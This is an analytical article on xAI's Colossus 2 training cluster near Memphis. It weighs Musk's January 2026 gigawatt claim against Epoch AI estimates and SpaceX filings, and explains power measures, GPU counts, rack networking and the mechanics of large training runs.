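# Colossus 2: xAI's gigawatt-scale AI training cluster in Memphis

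## What Musk announced in January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced on his social network, X, that Colossus 2 was operational. His AI company, xAI, built the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok, the family of AI models behind the chatbot of the same name. Musk called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts (GW) in April. In the short post, he did not say how many processors the cluster had, whether the gigawatt figure covered only the chips or the whole site, or whether it included equipment that was installed but not running.

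Two days later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data center construction by satellite, estimated that the site was far below a gigawatt and expected it to reach one only in May. SpaceX, which bought xAI the following month, still says it was "the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted to US regulators before selling shares to the public.

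Musk's post is dated January 17, though some reports date the announcement to Monday, January 19. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a reprint of a Tom's Hardware article, gives the later date in its text, but it also reproduces Musk's post with the January 17 date and Epoch AI's reply dated January 19. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, a Ukrainian news item about the announcement, was published on the afternoon of January 18, which rules out January 19.

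Most early coverage accepted the 1 GW figure without questioning it. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported that the cluster already exceeded San Francisco's peak electricity demand, while Komersant made the same comparison for the 1.5 GW due in April.

### xAI, Grok and the change of names

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated mission of understanding the universe. Its main product is Grok, which people can use inside X or through a separate app. Grok first came out in November 2023, and SpaceX counts four major versions since then. xAI has owned X since March 2025. On January 6, 2026, eleven days before Musk's post, xAI (2026) reported that it had raised $20 billion and was training its next flagship model, Grok 5.

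SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, as Gerut reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). The company was renamed SpaceXAI on July 6. On October 4, Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

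### Why training takes a cluster

A language model such as Grok consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets those numbers. The software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the actual continuation, works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly at once. A training run repeats these steps with new batches for weeks or months, over trillions of words.

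Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. xAI said it had used as much computing on this stage for the Grok 4 series as companies normally use on the first. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the company runs the finished model for its users, which is called inference.

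Almost all of the work in both cases is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications in a table do not depend on one another. This suits the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that was first designed to draw images and does thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes the GPUs in both of xAI's Memphis data centers.

One GPU cannot train a leading model because the parameters would not fit in its memory and the calculation would take longer than a human lifetime. Engineers therefore divide the work among groups of GPUs. Each group holds a copy of the model and processes a share of each batch of training data. It calculates corrections to the model's parameters, and the groups then combine their corrections so that all the copies are identical again before the next step. Within a group, the GPUs hold different parts of the model and exchange intermediate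 results even more often.

The chips are put in one place because of the pooling. It happens at every step and involves an enormous amount of data, and in the usual method no group of GPUs can start the next step until the slowest group has finished the current one. Short cables and a fast network let the GPUs spend most of their time calculating, whereas slow links between distant cities would keep them waiting for much of it. A cluster is a set of GPUs on one fast network, and "coherent", the word SpaceX uses in its filing, means that they can all work together on a single run. Ten data centers of 10,000 GPUs each, connected only by ordinary internet links, would not be a coherent cluster of 100,000.

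In *xAI's Colossus 2*, the chip-industry analysts Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) ranked xAI's first Memphis data center as the largest fully operational single coherent cluster. They excluded Google from the comparison because it had become expert at training across several data centers.

Inference depends much less on the network between sites. Each user's question is a separate job, which a company can send to any suitable free machine, including a rented one in another state. xAI worked this way in 2025. In a July 22 post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Musk wrote that the first Memphis data center was for training Grok and that cloud providers did the inference. But this division is a choice, since the same GPUs can do either job. SpaceX's glossary defines an "AI training cluster" as a system for training *and running* advanced models, so the word "training" in its claim does not mean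 that the cluster only trains models.

### Watts and watt-hours

Companies quote a cluster's size in watts partly because chip counts are misleading when a new GPU does the work of two or three old ones. They also run short of electricity. SpaceX lists power generation, along with chip manufacturing and data center infrastructure, as a key constraint on AI growth.

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy is measured in watt-hours, and a one-watt device uses one watt-hour every hour. A cluster that draws one gigawatt, or a billion watts, uses one gigawatt-hour every hour and about 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year at that level. At half load it would use half as much energy, but its owner could still fairly call it a gigawatt cluster.

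A Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore republished equates a gigawatt with the electricity supply of about 750,000 American homes, or 32 kilowatt-hours per home per day. The average American household uses a little under 30, so the comparison is roughly right, and the true figure is if anything somewhat above 800,000 homes. This is based on average use, and the same gigawatt would supply far fewer homes on a hot August evening with the air conditioners on.

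### Colossus 1

xAI's first Memphis data center, now usually called Colossus 1, stands on Paul R. Lowry Road in a building where Electrolux once made household appliances. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on the conversion began in April 2024. xAI switched the machine on over the Labor Day weekend, at the start of September, with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Fortune (2024) reported that no other single AI cluster had as many, and quoted Musk as calling it "the most powerful AI training system in the world" and putting the whole job at 122 days. So the January 2026 post was not his first superlative about a computer in Memphis, and on the number of chips, at least, the earlier one had support.

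By February 2025 the building held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the slightly newer H200s. In July xAI added 30,000 GB200s, a version of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell GPU, which brought the total to the 230,000 in Musk's July post. Anthropic, a competitor of xAI's, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of the site's computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1's computing equipment in September 2024 required 139 megawatts (MW), or 0.139 gigawatts. That is 1,390 watts for each of the 100,000 H100 GPUs, including its share of the surrounding servers, which is slightly more than an average American home uses. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 720,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW for Colossus 1's full 230,000 GPUs, so a one-gigawatt Colossus 2 would be about three times as large if measured the same way.

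On January 6, shortly before Musk's post, xAI claimed to have ended 2025 with more than a million "H100 GPU equivalents", a measure of computing capacity, at the two sites together. Epoch AI counts the 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 1 as about 76,000 H100s, or roughly two and a half each, and estimates 276,000 H100-equivalents for the whole building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 278,000 for Colossus 2 in mid-January. The total is about 554,000, a little over half of xAI's figure, and the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. xAI did not publish its calculation, but it may have counted chips that were not yet running or converted new chips to H100-equivalents at a higher rate.

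### The Colossus 2 site

On March 7, 2025, xAI acquired a Memphis warehouse of about one million square feet for Colossus 2, along with two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. As with the Electrolux factory, the building already existed, so the company could start by installing equipment. In the July 2025 post, Musk planned for 550,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs, with the first going online within weeks.

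The warehouse is close to the state line, and its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI acquired the disused plant, formerly owned by the utility Duke Energy, in mid-2025 and began installing gas turbines across the grounds. Power lines run from there to Memphis, where xAI installed Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, near the data center. According to the data center tracker Cleanview, Colossus 2 still took no power from the public grid in mid-2026 and depended entirely on the Southaven turbines.

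On December 30, 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI had bought a third building, called MACROHARDRR, that would bring the company's training capacity to almost 2 GW. He did not say where it was, as Varghese noted in *Musk's xAI buys third building to expand AI compute power* (2025). The Information, a technology news site, had already found it in property records, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) repeated the site's finding that the building was in Southaven, next to Colossus 2. The state confirmed the town on January 8. The Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) describes a building that xAI was refitting near its power plant, with operations due to start in February.

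This building's name is a joke at Microsoft's expense. It is easy to confuse with Macrohard, an xAI software project meant to imitate the work of an entire software company, and 3DTested gives "Macrohard" as the code name of Colossus 2 as a whole. The 2 GW target was for all of xAI's sites together, as the governor's announcement makes plain, but Teslarati presented it as the target for Colossus 2 alone.

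What counts as Colossus 2 has also changed. In January 2026 the governor's office treated the Southaven building as a new data center, separate from the existing ones in Tennessee. By June, SpaceX was defining Colossus 2 in a filing as its data centers "in Memphis, Tennessee and in Southaven, Mississippi". SpaceX put the combined computing power of Colossus and Colossus 2 at approximately 1.0 GW in that filing, while Musk's January post had attributed a full gigawatt to Colossus 2 alone.

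The site has kept expanding southward. Epoch AI, which numbers the buildings within Colossus 2 separately, saw that Building 3 had half a roof in June 2026 and expects xAI to complete it in early 2027. In November, ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that Musk had announced two more data centers for Colossus 2, named Gun Range and Spam, both in Southaven and due by the end of the year.

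## What counts as a gigawatt

Companies, analysts and reporters all give the size of AI data centers in gigawatts, but they do not all measure the same thing. The number can refer to at least five quantities, and a site under construction can have a different value for each of them on the same day:

- planned capacity, which the owner has announced or begun to build;
- installed rated power, which is the number of GPUs in the building multiplied by what each draws at full load, including its share of the server around it;
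- IT power, the most electricity that the site can both deliver to its computing equipment and remove again as heat;
- facility power, which adds the cooling machinery, the losses in transformers and cables, the lighting and so on;
- consumption, which a meter would show at a given moment.

Planned capacity is the loosest of these measures, because a planned gigawatt may not yet have a gigawatt of electricity to run it. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 GW under construction across all of SpaceX's sites at the start of November and had identified more than 9 GW in total. SpaceX's own estimate for 2027 had risen to about 13 GW. They noted that SpaceX now builds so fast that it often finds the power supply only after construction has begun. By their count, Musk controlled more than 8 GW of power, less than the data center capacity on its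 way.

Some plans are stated in chips rather than gigawatts. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX eventually wants a million GPUs at its two Memphis-area sites. At roughly two kilowatts each, they would need about 2 GW, excluding cooling.

### From the GPU to the whole site

Two formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* connect the number of GPUs to the power of the site:

IT power = number of GPUs × server power per GPU × 1.14

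Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per GPU covers the chip and its share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The factor of 1.14 allows for the other computing equipment in the building, such as storage and the switches that connect the servers. Epoch AI chose the factor after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for a GB200 system.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally an average, calculated by dividing the energy a data center uses over some period by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI instead compares peak capacities, which it expects to give a slightly higher ratio because cooling takes the most power on hot summer days. Its default is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about 1.3 as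 the typical factor. Colossus 2 could well be higher because it relies on air-cooled equipment, which tends to need more power than equipment that cools by evaporation.

The two factors multiply to about 1.5, so a gigawatt of GPU servers needs a site of roughly 1.5 gigawatts. Construction costs per gigawatt differ by the same ratio, depending on which power is counted. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the same buildings cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

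Even a single organization's figures can be hard to compare over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked facility power and forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February 2026. Its current page for the site leads with IT power, which it put at 946 MW in mid-June. That is equivalent to about 1.23 GW of facility power, so Colossus 2 had already passed a gigawatt on the measure used in the forecast, even though its IT power had not. The forecast was still too early, since the April estimate of 490 MW of IT power converts to only about 640 MW of facility power.

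### About two kilowatts per GPU

SpaceX disclosed enough in its registration statement to work out the power per GPU. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of what SpaceX calls "compute power", or 1.91 kilowatts per GPU. The second had 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW, or 2.0 kilowatts per GPU. Together they had 220,000 GPUs and 430 MW, an average of 1.95 kilowatts per GPU.

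Counts of Nvidia's GB200 are ambiguous. The GB200 is strictly a "superchip" with two GPUs, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they give such numbers, and it treats SpaceX's figures this way.

It is less clear what "compute power" includes. Epoch AI takes it to mean the power of the GPU servers alone, so it multiplies by 1.14 to get IT power, which raises the first cluster's figure from 210 MW to 239 MW. Epoch found this consistent with the cooling equipment visible at the time, but estimates from cooling equipment are too rough to distinguish between two figures only 14 percent apart.

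SpaceX also described a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW, and Musk's July 2025 plan was for 550,000 GPUs in all. On Epoch AI's reading, and at the typical factor of 1.3, the three stages look like this:

| GPUs at Colossus 2 | Rated power | IT power (× 1.14) | Facility power (× 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220,000, the first two clusters | 430 MW | 490 MW | 640 MW |
| 440,000, with the next phase | 830 MW | 950 MW | 1,230 MW |
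| 550,000, the July 2025 plan | 1,075 MW | 1,225 MW | 1,590 MW |

If SpaceX's "compute power" already includes all the computing equipment, the 1.14 does not apply. The full 550,000 GPUs would then need about 1.07 GW of IT power, and the facility as a whole would need about 1.4 GW.

With 440,000 GPUs (the middle row), Colossus 2 is a gigawatt site by facility power but not by rated power. It is hard to classify by IT power because the total is so close to a gigawatt. SpaceX said only that the next phase would be "over 400" megawatts. If the GB300s in that phase draw 2.0 kilowatts each, like the earlier ones, they need 440 MW, which brings the whole site's IT power to about 990 MW.

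At the average of 1.95 kilowatts per GPU, a site reaches a gigawatt of facility power at about 345,000 GPUs, a gigawatt of IT power at about 450,000, and a gigawatt of rated power at about 510,000. Between 345,000 and 510,000 GPUs, it is a gigawatt data center by some of these measures but not others.

In January 2026 Colossus 2 was far below that range, if Epoch AI is right that only the first cluster was running. That cluster's 110,000 GPUs come to 210 MW of rated power, or about 310 MW for the facility. Adding the second cluster would bring the facility to 640 MW. The choice of measure can change a figure by about half, which is far too little to bring either one or two clusters to a gigawatt. Of the five quantities, only planned capacity was that large.

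### SpaceX's nameplate figure

SpaceX reports its computing capacity to investors as "Nameplate Compute Draw". It multiplies the number of GPUs of each type installed in its data centers at the end of the quarter by that type's "all-in power draw". SpaceX warns that the result is not actual consumption or utilization. The figure also excludes power for cooling, distribution losses, lighting, security systems and other building overhead.

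The metric counts a GPU from the day workers install it, even if it is waiting for power, cooling or software, so it can overstate the computing capacity in use. But it understates the power a site needs to run all its GPUs at once, which is about 1.3 GW for each nameplate gigawatt if "all-in" covers all of the computing equipment and about 1.5 GW if it covers only the servers.

On March 31, 2026, the figure was 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported that the total had reached 1.4 GW at the end of June, up from 400 MW a year earlier. By September 30 it was 1.7 GW, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, expected nearly 2 GW by the end of October and 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year.

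SpaceX and the press do not always keep to the careful definition. On the August call, Johnsen gave the 1.4 GW as "nameplate compute" and in the next sentence forecast over 2 GW of "compute capacity", while Musk talked about compute that would be "online" by the end of 2027. Elsewhere in the registration statement, SpaceX says that the two sites "provide" about a gigawatt of compute power. Fortune used the same verb in July, when the figure was one quarter out of date. A reader would naturally take "provide" to mean that a gigawatt of GPUs was running, which the metric cannot establish.

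### The missing 250 megawatts

The GPUs that SpaceX has disclosed do not add up to 1.0 GW. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 come to 430 MW, and Epoch AI estimates 340 MW for Colossus 1, which makes 770 MW in total. This total mixes two measures, though, because the 340 MW is IT power and the 430 MW is probably server power.

One way to measure both sites on the same basis is to use SpaceX's own numbers. SpaceX gives about 130 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, or 1.3 kW each. At that rate, the building's 200,000 H100s and H200s need 260 MW. Its 30,000 GB200s add 57 MW at 1.91 kW each. That makes about 320 MW for Colossus 1 and 750 MW for both sites, 250 MW short of a gigawatt. Using IT power for both sites instead gives 830 MW, still 170 MW short. Neither total rounds to 1.0 GW, which would take at least 950 MW.

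The missing power is probably not at Colossus 1. Epoch AI notes that when Anthropic rented all of that site's capacity in May, it described the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. That fits the 320 MW estimate well.

The simplest explanation is that SpaceX had installed GPUs at Colossus 2 that were not yet running. The disclosed clusters include only what it had brought online, whereas the nameplate figure includes everything installed. At 2.0 kilowatts each, 250 MW would be 125,000 GB300s, more than half of the next phase. That is a lot of idle hardware, but not implausible at a site that was about to double in size.

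The nameplate figures for other dates complicate this. Here is the same comparison for the three dates on which there is enough information to make it:

| Date | SpaceX's nameplate figure | Known GPUs at SpaceX's ratings | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 400 MW | 320 MW | 340 MW |
| March 31, 2026 | 1,000 MW | 750 MW | 830 MW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1,400 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,290 MW |

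The first row assumes that the 30,000 GB200s Musk announced at Colossus 1 in July 2025 were already in place at the end of June. The last row assumes that the next phase at Colossus 2 was complete by mid-June 2026, as Epoch AI believes.

There is a gap on every date. Idle GPUs from the next phase could explain the gap in March, but those same GPUs should not explain the one in June, because the known total includes that phase by then. SpaceX would need to have installed another batch of about the same size in the meantime. It may have done so, since it had promised "at least" 220,000 GPUs and the nameplate figure rose by another 300 MW over the summer. If SpaceX always installs GPUs a few months before it can switch them on, a gap like this would appear at the end of each quarter. For June 2025, though, it would have to have been more than three months ahead, because Epoch AI matches the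 first cluster at Colossus 2 to a satellite image from October 19.

Another possibility is that the "all-in power draw" of each GPU is higher than the power in SpaceX's cluster figures. It would have to be a fifth to a third higher, depending on the date. If it were a quarter higher, the next phase should have added about 500 MW to the nameplate figure between March and June, but SpaceX reported an increase of about 400 MW. The figures are rounded to the nearest 100 MW, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

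The definition also refers to GPUs in "our data centers" without naming the data centers, so SpaceX could be counting some GPUs outside Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It is unlikely to be counting many, because it attributes the approximately 1.0 GW to those two sites alone.

My best guess is a mixture of idle GPUs and a higher rating, but I can't check this because SpaceX has not published how many GPUs of each type it had installed at each site or how much power it assigns to each type.

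Subtracting 320 MW for Colossus 1 leaves at most about 680 MW for Colossus 2 on March 31, more than ten weeks after Musk's post. The same subtraction gives about 1,080 MW on June 30, so by SpaceX's measure, Colossus 2 alone passed a gigawatt during the second quarter of 2026.

### Why no meter reading settles it

A local utility can meter the electricity used by a site on the public grid, but it can't measure all of Colossus 2's consumption. The site ran on its own turbines until at least mid-2026, and that electricity never passed through the utility's equipment, so the readings from that period belong to the company. The site now also has a grid connection, but the utility can record only the share it delivers.

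Outsiders therefore rely on permits, which list the generators a company plans to install, and satellite images, which show how much cooling equipment has arrived. Thermal images from drones can help show whether that equipment is running. This evidence mostly gives an upper limit on the power the computers can draw. It is also imprecise. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 946 MW, that would mean a range from roughly 680 MW to 1.3 GW.

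The uncertainty is probably smaller for Colossus 2 because SpaceX has disclosed chip counts, which Epoch AI trusts more than cooling equipment. However, the 946 MW figure is SpaceX's 830 MW multiplied by 1.14, so its agreement with the company's figures doesn't confirm them. The independent evidence comes from the cooling equipment and the turbines.

Even if SpaceX published a power reading, it would not directly show the cluster's computing capacity. A meter at the edge of the site would measure facility power, including cooling that varies with the weather, so readers would still have to estimate the computers' share. A meter at the turbines would also count electricity used to charge the batteries. GPUs draw less than their rated power when they are idle or waiting for data, so even a complete gigawatt cluster would often draw less than a gigawatt. A reading of 800 MW could come from a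 site with about 615 MW of IT power running at full load, or from a much larger site running at partial load.

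## The chips and the network that joins them

Colossus 2 runs on two versions of the same Nvidia product, the GB200 and the GB300. Both pair GPUs with Grace, a general-purpose Nvidia processor. The GB300 has the newer GPU, Blackwell Ultra, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026).

### Inside the rack

Nvidia sells both versions mainly as a complete rack, the NVL72, which contains 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Each rack has 18 trays with four GPUs and two Grace processors apiece, and nine trays of switches. Ontiveros and colleagues listed the 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1 as NVL72s, and Colossus 2 very probably uses the same racks. Its first 110,000 GB200s would fill about 1,530 racks. At SpaceX's rating of 1.91 kilowatts per GPU, one rack draws almost 140 kilowatts, about as much as 110 average American homes.

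The GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own GPU-to-GPU connection, which runs through copper cables at the back of the rack. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second and receive 900 gigabytes per second at the same time, for a total bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. Every GPU has a link to every switch chip in the rack, so data pass through only one switch on the way to any of the other 71 GPUs. Programmers can therefore treat the rack almost as a single processor, with about 13 terabytes of fast memory in a GB200 rack and 20 terabytes in a GB300 rack.

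The H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 work in much smaller groups. Lockwood, in a technical profile of that site, describes servers with eight GPUs each and racks with eight servers. In that generation, NVLink connects only GPUs in the same server and gives each one half the bandwidth of the newer version. Data must travel over the building's network to reach a GPU in another server, even one in the same rack.

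### Between the racks

Most of the public detail about xAI's network concerns Colossus 1. NVIDIA supplied that site with Spectrum-X, its version of Ethernet for AI clusters (NVIDIA, 2024). Ethernet is the standard that connects ordinary offices and data centers, but many AI clusters of the time used InfiniBand, a more specialized alternative. Kennedy toured the building for the hardware site ServeTheHome and described it in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*. Supermicro, which supplied about half the racks, sponsored the tour.

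Lockwood, who draws on that tour, counts nine network cards in each eight-GPU server at Colossus 1. Each GPU has its own card, and the ninth connects the server to a separate network. Supermicro also lists one network connection per GPU for this type of system, which it sells in units of 256 GPUs across five racks. Each card carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second, in each direction. An H100 can therefore send data to the other seven GPUs in its server nine times as fast as to a GPU in another server.

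The cards connect to a tree of switches with three layers. In a tree that keeps full bandwidth at every level, each switch uses half of its ports for the equipment below it and half for the switches above, except at the top, where all the ports face down. If every switch has *k* ports, the largest possible networks are:

Two layers: *k*² / 2 GPUs

Three layers: *k*³ / 4 GPUs

The Spectrum SN5600 switches at Colossus 1 each have 128 ports when they run at 400 gigabits per second. Two layers of them could connect up to 8,192 GPUs, and three layers up to 524,288. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needs three layers but uses about a fifth of the three-layer network's capacity.

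Much less is public about Colossus 2. Nvidia's standard designs provide 400 gigabits per second for each GPU in a GB200 rack and 800 in a GB300 rack, though xAI may have chosen a different design. It may also have changed its network supplier, so the Spectrum-X equipment at Colossus 1 is only weak evidence of what the newer site uses.

On September 24, 2026, Musk explained on X why the site's GPU counts come in multiples of 110,000. He said the main reason was the number of fiber-optic cables to the central switch, according to *马斯克放下豪言：SpaceX数据中心项目GPU数量到年底将翻一倍！* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) took this to mean the number of fibers that technicians can physically plug in.

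A three-layer tree of SN5600s at 400 gigabits could connect almost five times as many GPUs, so 110,000 is not a general limit for such networks. The limit probably comes from xAI's own layout, or from faster links, which use up a switch's capacity sooner. Musk's explanation does not cover how the blocks of 110,000 connect to one another. If each block has its own central switch, GPUs in different blocks may have to share less bandwidth than GPUs in the same block.

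### What the chips exchange at each training step

A worked example shows why the rack and the building need such different connections. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, that each 72-GPU rack holds one copy of it, and that 1,530 racks train it together. One step then goes roughly like this:

1. Each rack runs its share of the training text through its copy of the model. The 72 GPUs split the multiplications in every layer of the model among them and combine their partial results before starting the next layer. This takes hundreds of exchanges per step, all of them over NVLink.
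2. The rack works backward through the layers and calculates a correction for each parameter. At two bytes per correction, that makes 2 terabytes for the whole model, or about 28 gigabytes on each GPU.
3. Each GPU averages its 28 gigabytes with those of the 1,529 GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other racks. This traffic goes over the building's network.
4. All the GPUs apply the averaged corrections, which leaves every rack with an identical copy of the model again.

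The third step is called an all-reduce. A common method arranges the 1,530 GPUs in a ring and cuts the 28 gigabytes on each one into 1,530 pieces. Every GPU passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own corrections for the same parameters and passes the sum on. After almost one lap, each GPU holds the complete total for one piece, and a second lap distributes the totals to all the GPUs. Each GPU sends nearly 28 gigabytes per lap, or about 56 gigabytes in all, and this amount hardly changes with the number of racks.

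The exchange takes about 1.1 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second and about 0.6 seconds with the 800-gigabit cards of a standard GB300 rack. At NVLink speed it would take 0.06 seconds. A delay of about a second is tolerable once per step, since a step may last ten seconds or more. It would be too slow after every layer, so engineers try to keep layer-by-layer traffic inside the rack. A group of 72 GPUs gives them more room to do this than a group of eight, particularly for the models with several trillion parameters that SpaceX expects to train.

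Real training runs are more complicated. Engineers may spread one copy of the model over several racks. They also start sending the first corrections while the GPUs are still calculating the rest, so the GPUs spend less time waiting for the network.

### Slow links and failed GPUs

The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not define "coherent". In the ordinary engineering sense, a coherent cluster needs enough bandwidth between all its parts that the GPUs spend little of each training step waiting. It also needs software that keeps the GPUs synchronized and keeps working when some of them fail.

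One bad cable can slow down the whole cluster. In the ring, every piece of the corrections passes through every link, so a link at half speed makes the exchange take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.1. If the step normally takes ten seconds and nothing hides the delay, all 110,000 GPUs lose a tenth of their output, which is equivalent to switching off about 11,000 of them. Engineers on a large run therefore spend much of their time looking for equipment that is slow but hasn't failed.

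A GPU that fails outright stops the run in its simplest form, because the other GPUs wait for data that never arrive. The software then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model, and everything since that save is lost. The larger the cluster, the more often this happens:

Average time between failures = average time between failures of one GPU / number of GPUs

If each GPU, together with its share of the server and cables, caused one failure every five years, a run on 110,000 GPUs would stop every 24 minutes on average, and a run on 440,000 would stop every six. If each stop required five minutes of repeated work and restarting, the smaller run would lose about a fifth of its time and the larger one would make almost no progress. New hardware can fail more often than average. SpaceX notes, in a passage about sending chips into orbit, that defects in AI processors can cause failures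 early in their life.

Operators of very large clusters avoid this by letting a run continue without the failed part. If one of 1,530 racks drops out, the others can average their corrections without it, and the run loses less than a thousandth of its computing capacity until the rack is repaired. The software for this is hard to write, and larger runs need it more. A company with half a million networked GPUs may therefore get more done by running several medium-sized jobs than one enormous one.

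### How large a single run has been

The best evidence of a very large job comes from Colossus 1. Epoch AI cites a February 2025 statement from xAI that it was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", when the building had 200,000. xAI did not make clear in the statement how long these jobs lasted or whether they trained a released model. The statement is evidence against a rumor, repeated by Lockwood, that the building's original four halls of 25,000 GPUs were not designed to run as one system, although both could be true if xAI improved the connections between the halls after the first months. In July 2025 Musk called all 230,000 GPUs there "a single supercluster", but GPUs can share a network without running the same job.

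The evidence for Colossus 2 is mostly SpaceX's own description. The registration statement calls the site's data centers "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", which suggests that the cluster also includes Colossus 1. SpaceX's total of about 1.0 GW at the end of March combined both sites. On this reading, the two sites would have to work on a single training run for the gigawatt to be coherent.

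Training one model across both sites would be hard because the corrections from tens of thousands of GPUs would have to cross between them at every step, which takes a lot of bandwidth. Engineers can reduce this traffic by averaging the corrections within each site first and sending only the result across. Distance is a smaller problem, since the sites are roughly a dozen kilometers apart and light in a fiber covers that in about 60 microseconds. The mixture of chips would also cause delays. An H100 does about 40 percent as much work per second as a GB200, so with equal shares of the batch the newer GPUs would spend most of their time waiting. Giving the H100s smaller shares would fix that but make the software more complicated.

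SpaceX says that Colossus 2 is "powering training for our next frontier models, including Grok-5". The plural "models" suggests that the company divides the GPUs among several models. SpaceX doesn't say there how many GPUs the Grok 5 run uses, so the model could be training on one block of 110,000 GPUs or on the whole site.

Rentals also limit the size of xAI's own runs. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic, including all of those at Colossus 1, so xAI could no longer combine the two sites for a single run once Anthropic had moved in. Before then, the GPUs known to be running at both sites had a combined rated power of about 750 MW. With cooling included, the two facilities would have needed slightly more than a gigawatt to run them all.

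Excluding Anthropic's share, Colossus 2 had about 450,000 GPUs by September, with a rated power of roughly 0.9 GW. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Google's contract for about 110,000 more GPUs starts in October. That is one of Musk's blocks, which would be convenient to rent out as a unit if each block has its own central switch.

A gigawatt training run at Colossus 2 is technically conceivable, and the 150,000-GPU jobs suggest that xAI's engineers are good at this kind of work. But no public evidence shows that xAI has ever used all of Colossus 2 for a single run, let alone both sites.

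### The number of GPUs by date

SpaceX's registration statement gives the sizes of the first two clusters and a minimum size for the next phase, but not when they started. The table's dates for those stages come from Epoch AI, which matched SpaceX's numbers to satellite images, so they show when a cluster appeared to be in place. The rest of the table comes from Musk's posts of September 24.

| Date | GPUs added at Colossus 2 | Total | Status |
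|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 110,000 | Running |
| By April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 220,000 | Running |
| By June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300s | 440,000 | Running, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| By September 24, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 550,000 | In place, according to Musk |
| Around October 1, 2026 | 220,000 GB300s | 770,000 | Planned |
| November 2026 | 220,000 GB300s | 990,000 | Planned |
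| Late December 2026 | 220,000 GB300s | 1,210,000 | Planned, "with luck" |

The total of 550,000 matches Musk's July 2025 plan for the site.

News reports differ on exactly what he said in September. 央广网 reports that the site already had the 550,000 GPUs, while 凤凰网 reports that they were already running. 央广网 and iXBT give the date for the next 220,000 as "next week", whereas 凤凰网 gives it as "this weekend". iXBT adds that these were due to become *fully* operational, which could mean that some were already working.

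The more important ambiguity is whether the next 220,000 were part of the 440,000 GB300s that Musk had just listed. Most reports treated them as additional. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, added all three batches to the 550,000 to get 1.21 million. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gave 1.44 million, which is the same total plus the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The 220,000 were probably additional. If they were part of the 550,000, only 330,000 GPUs would have been running in September, fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for June.

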